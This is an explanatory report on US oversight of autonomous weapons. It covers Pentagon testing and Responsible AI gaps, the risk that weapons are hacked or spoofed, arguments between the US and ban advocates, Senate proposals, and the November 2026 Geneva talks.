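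The department's testing policies have weaknesses that more staff alone would not fix. GAO's December 2025 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, compared them with the practices of leading product developers. The policies did not consistently require programmes to involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product or gather feedback from users throughout, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, although DOT&E promises in its *2025 Annual Report* to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy.

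### Progress on Responsible AI

For weapons that use AI, senior reviewers must also check that the weapon is consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which summarises GAO's report of October 14, 2026. The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it.

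The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

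An unfinished line of effort doesn't mean that any particular weapon is unsafe. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four said that their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies.

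The projects included automatic target recognition, but the survey was not specifically about autonomous weapons. GAO cautioned that the results do not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent said that commercial partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. Testers who cannot inspect a model's training data will struggle to find out whether someone has corrupted that data.

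GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email, and both remained open in late October.

The AI office has also lost some of its independence. Its head, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, monitors the AI and cybersecurity of autonomous weapons and advises the secretary about them. According to GAO, this officer reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department transferred the office to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary helps decide which autonomous weapons enter formal development, oversees their developmental testing and can request a waiver. The move may bring AI specialists closer to the people who set testing standards, but an officer with doubts about a weapon may now have to challenge a superior who helped approve its development. The under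 secretary has no vote on fielding, which limits this conflict.

### How many weapons have gone through review

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet inferred that either no programme had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. The first explanation is plausible because the most advanced autonomous projects were still experiments in 2023, and the review does not apply to early research, but the statement did not include a count of waivers.

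By January 2023 the department had become less forthcoming. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, asked how the department had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons. Neither answer shows whether senior officials have ever rejected a weapon, or sent one back, because it was too easy to hack or tamper with.

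## Safeguards or a ban: the US case and its critics

The United States argues that careful design, testing and approval would address hacking and tampering better than a ban on autonomous weapons. It has made this case mainly in Geneva, where governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

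### The US case

In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States based its argument on the law of war. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Machines have no legal duties, so the people who use an autonomous weapon must answer for what it attacks. The law does not forbid weapons that select their own targets, and two US ship defence systems, Aegis and Phalanx, have done so for decades.

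The United States and six allies proposed draft articles in 2023 that would spell out how this law applies. The articles would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, for example, or to carry out attacks for which no commander is responsible. Soldiers could rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence, which depends partly on how well they can expect the function to perform. That rule would cover some cases of hacking and deception. A commander who knew that cheap decoys fooled a weapon's seeker would struggle to justify using the weapon beside a market.

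US officials also argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, because armed forces would keep using "dumb" weapons instead of more accurate ones. They distinguish judgment from control. In their view, an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends has full control but exercises almost no judgment. They also argue that automation can sometimes carry out a person's intentions better than the person can. They cite an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

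Two further arguments concern adversaries. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are jammed and older systems might fail. It also reports senior officials as saying that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the State Department's view that a treaty would hobble the countries that obeyed it.

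The US papers give hacking much less space. In 2019 the governments in Geneva adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop these weapons should consider physical security and "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) covers this principle in two sentences, one of which quotes the 2012 directive's rule on anti-tamper mechanisms and information assurance. The paper proposes several pages of conclusions on the law of war for the other governments to adopt, but none on hacking.

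The other sentence acknowledges that responsible development involves issues "not addressed specifically by" the law of war. In the same document, officials write that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions does not in itself violate that law. An enemy who hacked a US weapon could therefore make it kill civilians without any American breaking the law, as long as the weapon's users had taken due care. The claim that existing law is enough is weaker for hacking than for attacks the users intend.

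The United States tried to fill part of this gap in February 2023 by launching a voluntary agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Its measures on testing, auditing and deactivation closely follow the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles. The US submission says these measures would reduce the risk of "malicious exploitation" if states carried them out effectively, but the declaration has no way to enforce them.

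Defenders of Directive 3000.09 also say that critics and some supporters misunderstand it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and analysts often cite a nonexistent requirement for a human "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* makes the same point and calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". The written checklist is demanding, but outsiders cannot judge how rigorously officials apply it because the department has never published a review.

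### The objections of Human Rights Watch and Harvard

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the new directive in February 2023. They welcomed some changes, including the geographic limits on engagements, but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks it recognises.

One of the critics' main objections was that the deputy secretary can waive senior review in an urgent case. Congress has since passed two laws that require more disclosure but still allow the review to be waived. The law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver, and the earlier one requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

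The two groups also objected to secrecy. The department has a good reason not to publish the weaknesses a review uncovers, since an enemy could use them, but that reason does not apply to the number of weapons officials have approved, rejected or exempted.

A third complaint was that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, leaving out the CIA, the police and border agencies. The department has no power to regulate those bodies, so this is a criticism of Congress and the White House. The directive also permits foreign sales under existing security rules, and the groups warned that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. The anti-tamper check before an export mainly protects US secrets.

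The groups asked why the department had deleted the phrase about losing control to outsiders from the rule on robust weapons. An official replied that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that removing it was cleaner. This does not answer the objection, because the deleted phrase was about an enemy hijacking a weapon, which has little to do with how closely a US operator should supervise it. A better reply would have been that the separate design rule still covers hijacking.

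Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want a treaty that bans both weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons under rules that preserved human control. These would probably include ships' missile defences, so the ban would be partial.

The ban on targeting people would make some hacks less dangerous, because a weapon never built to recognise people would be harder for an intruder to turn on a crowd. However, a decoy could still draw a radar-hunting drone to a hospital, and the treaty might allow such a drone.

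### One flaw in many weapons

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a flaw or a successful hack could affect every copy of an autonomous weapon before people could intervene. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at once.

A hypothetical case shows how requiring operator approval could limit the damage from tampering. Suppose a force launches 200 munitions, each due to strike once within the next hour, and a corrupted update has made all of them choose the wrong targets. If the strikes are evenly spaced and the commander needs 15 minutes to notice and stop them, about 50 munitions will already have struck. If operators had to approve each strike and rejected nine in ten of the bad ones, about five would get through in the same time.

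Human approval doesn't protect against a hack if the operators see the same false data as the weapon or have no time to check it. In the first phase of the Gaza war, Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. An operator working at that speed would be unlikely to notice that someone had altered the list of targets.

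The department can reply that its directive already limits where and for how long a weapon may attack, and that many of its defensive weapons have a supervisor who can stop them. Such limits would reduce the damage in the example, but they would not prevent the 50 strikes if all 200 munitions were within their permitted area and time.

In its submission, the United States also argues that responsible states have used autonomous weapons for years without the escalation that critics fear. But weapons with a long service record can still fail seriously. The submission lists the Patriot air defence system among its examples, and in 2003 Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three aircrew, without any enemy hacking. Those batteries were also few in number and confined to one theatre of war, so their record is little guide to what a capable opponent could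 do to a large fleet of cheap drones.

Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* reports that Scharre's answer to the problem was to keep humans "in the loop". A government can adopt that policy without a treaty, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), he said that rapid changes in the technology made it hard to judge whether such weapons would save lives or cause more accidents.

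### Can anyone show in advance that a weapon is secure?

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants states to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Interpreted strictly, such a ban could rule out many weapons that use AI to recognise targets, because nobody can yet show that such a weapon will resist every adversarial input.

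US officials do not claim that testing can eliminate this risk. They compare autonomous weapons with the alternatives, which also fail and can also be deceived by an enemy. This comparison is a reasonable standard for a system that intercepts missiles over open sea, where the ship would probably be hit otherwise. It is much less reassuring for a weapon that targets people in a city, because an opponent may find a reliable way to make it attack civilians and the army could choose another weapon.

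The same question arose in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, but did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use", which would leave its own testers and officials to decide when a model was reliable enough.

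The Pentagon's subsequent agreement with OpenAI refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. Those requirements are less strict than they sound, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

Amodei's warning deserves some weight because developers know their models' failures well. But it concerned large general-purpose models, and a munition's seeker may use a much smaller one that testers can examine more thoroughly. The warning was also about reliability in general, and a model reliable enough for ordinary use could still be easy for a determined opponent to fool.

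### Are remotely controlled weapons safer?

A ban on autonomous weapons would leave armed forces with many remotely controlled ones, and an enemy can hack those too. The simple attacks that GAO described in 2018 exploited bad passwords and unencrypted communications, neither of which is specific to autonomous weapons. In 2009 US officials acknowledged that Iraqi militants had used cheap commercial software to intercept video from American drones, though the militants did not take control of the aircraft.

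A weapon that needs no communications link after launch has no control signal for an enemy to jam or take over, but someone could still tamper with it during software updates or maintenance.

Whether autonomy or remote control is more secure therefore depends on the attack. Autonomy helps most against jamming, while remote control helps most against deception that a person can recognise, such as a decoy that looks wrong on video. Neither has a clear advantage against a corrupted software update, unless the remotely controlled weapon has a separate safety device that keeps it from firing without a human command. Supporters of a ban have a stronger argument about how far the damage could spread than about how easily an intruder could get in.

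### Could anyone check that states obeyed a ban?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have trouble telling whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that does not, and its owner may be able to turn one into the other by changing the software after the inspectors leave. To let inspectors check the software, a state would have to show foreigners the code that its anti-tamper measures are supposed to protect.

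The US submission also suggests that weapons could automatically log their operation, which would help investigators establish how a weapon had selected its target. But a state that broke the ban could falsify the logs or refuse to share them, and a skilled intruder might alter them.

It is unclear from past weapons bans how much a lack of inspections matters. The convention under which governments meet in Geneva has banned blinding laser weapons since the 1990s without inspections, and no country is known to have used them widely. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Autonomous weapons look closer to the Soviet case in one respect, because militaries expect them to be very useful.

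This supports the US concern about rivals, but it does not show that a treaty would be worthless. A ban could still discourage open sales and large deployments, and give soldiers and companies grounds to refuse to take part. The voluntary rules the United States prefers would be no easier to verify.

### Proposals in the Senate

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include ways to intervene, stop an attack and restore manual control. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it did not intend a general ban. The draft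 would prohibit autonomous systems and AI only from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be especially useful against hacking, because several units might each dismiss a strange incident as minor, while comparing their reports would suggest an attack. The testing office would have to confirm that weapons work against enemies who adapt, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

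The requirements for supervision and manual control could conflict with one of the main US arguments for autonomy, which is that autonomous weapons can keep operating when the enemy jams their communications. A distant operator cannot supervise a weapon whose link is jammed. The department would have to show that the weapon allowed supervision in principle, or Congress would have to accept that the weapon could not be used for some missions.

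Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill addresses tampering more directly. It would turn the department's rules on anti-tamper measures, cybersecurity and resistance to spoofing into law, but only for weapons that use AI. It would also require weapons to comply with the AI Ethical Principles and the Responsible AI plan as they stood on January 1, 2025, so the department could not weaken these requirements by rewriting its guidance.

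Schiff's bill went to the Armed Services Committee on June 8. Two days later the committee finished its own draft, which largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's draft still needed approval from the full Senate, the House and the president. By early December there was no public sign that either set of limits had become law.

### The Geneva decision

Most governments want to go further than the Senate committee. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, while the Congressional Research Service counts about 30 that call for a preemptive ban. Many governments therefore seem to want binding rules, but not necessarily a ban on all autonomous weapons.

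The United States entered the November 2026 conference proposing five more years of expert work on a nonbinding document. In a working paper quoted by Edwards, it argued that governments could adopt and update nonbinding rules more quickly as technology changed. The point is fair for hacking, because new attacks can appear long before diplomats could amend a treaty. But a treaty could still set a general duty to protect weapons and leave technical details to a document that experts update.

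Other governments wanted to move faster. The conference's chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany were willing to leave its legal status open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross said existing law does not do enough to address the specific risks of these weapons.

On November 21 the governments agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord, without committing to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The United States avoided a commitment to a treaty but did not get its five-year timetable. The convention works by consensus, so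 the United States, Russia or any other member could still block the text the experts produce by 2028.
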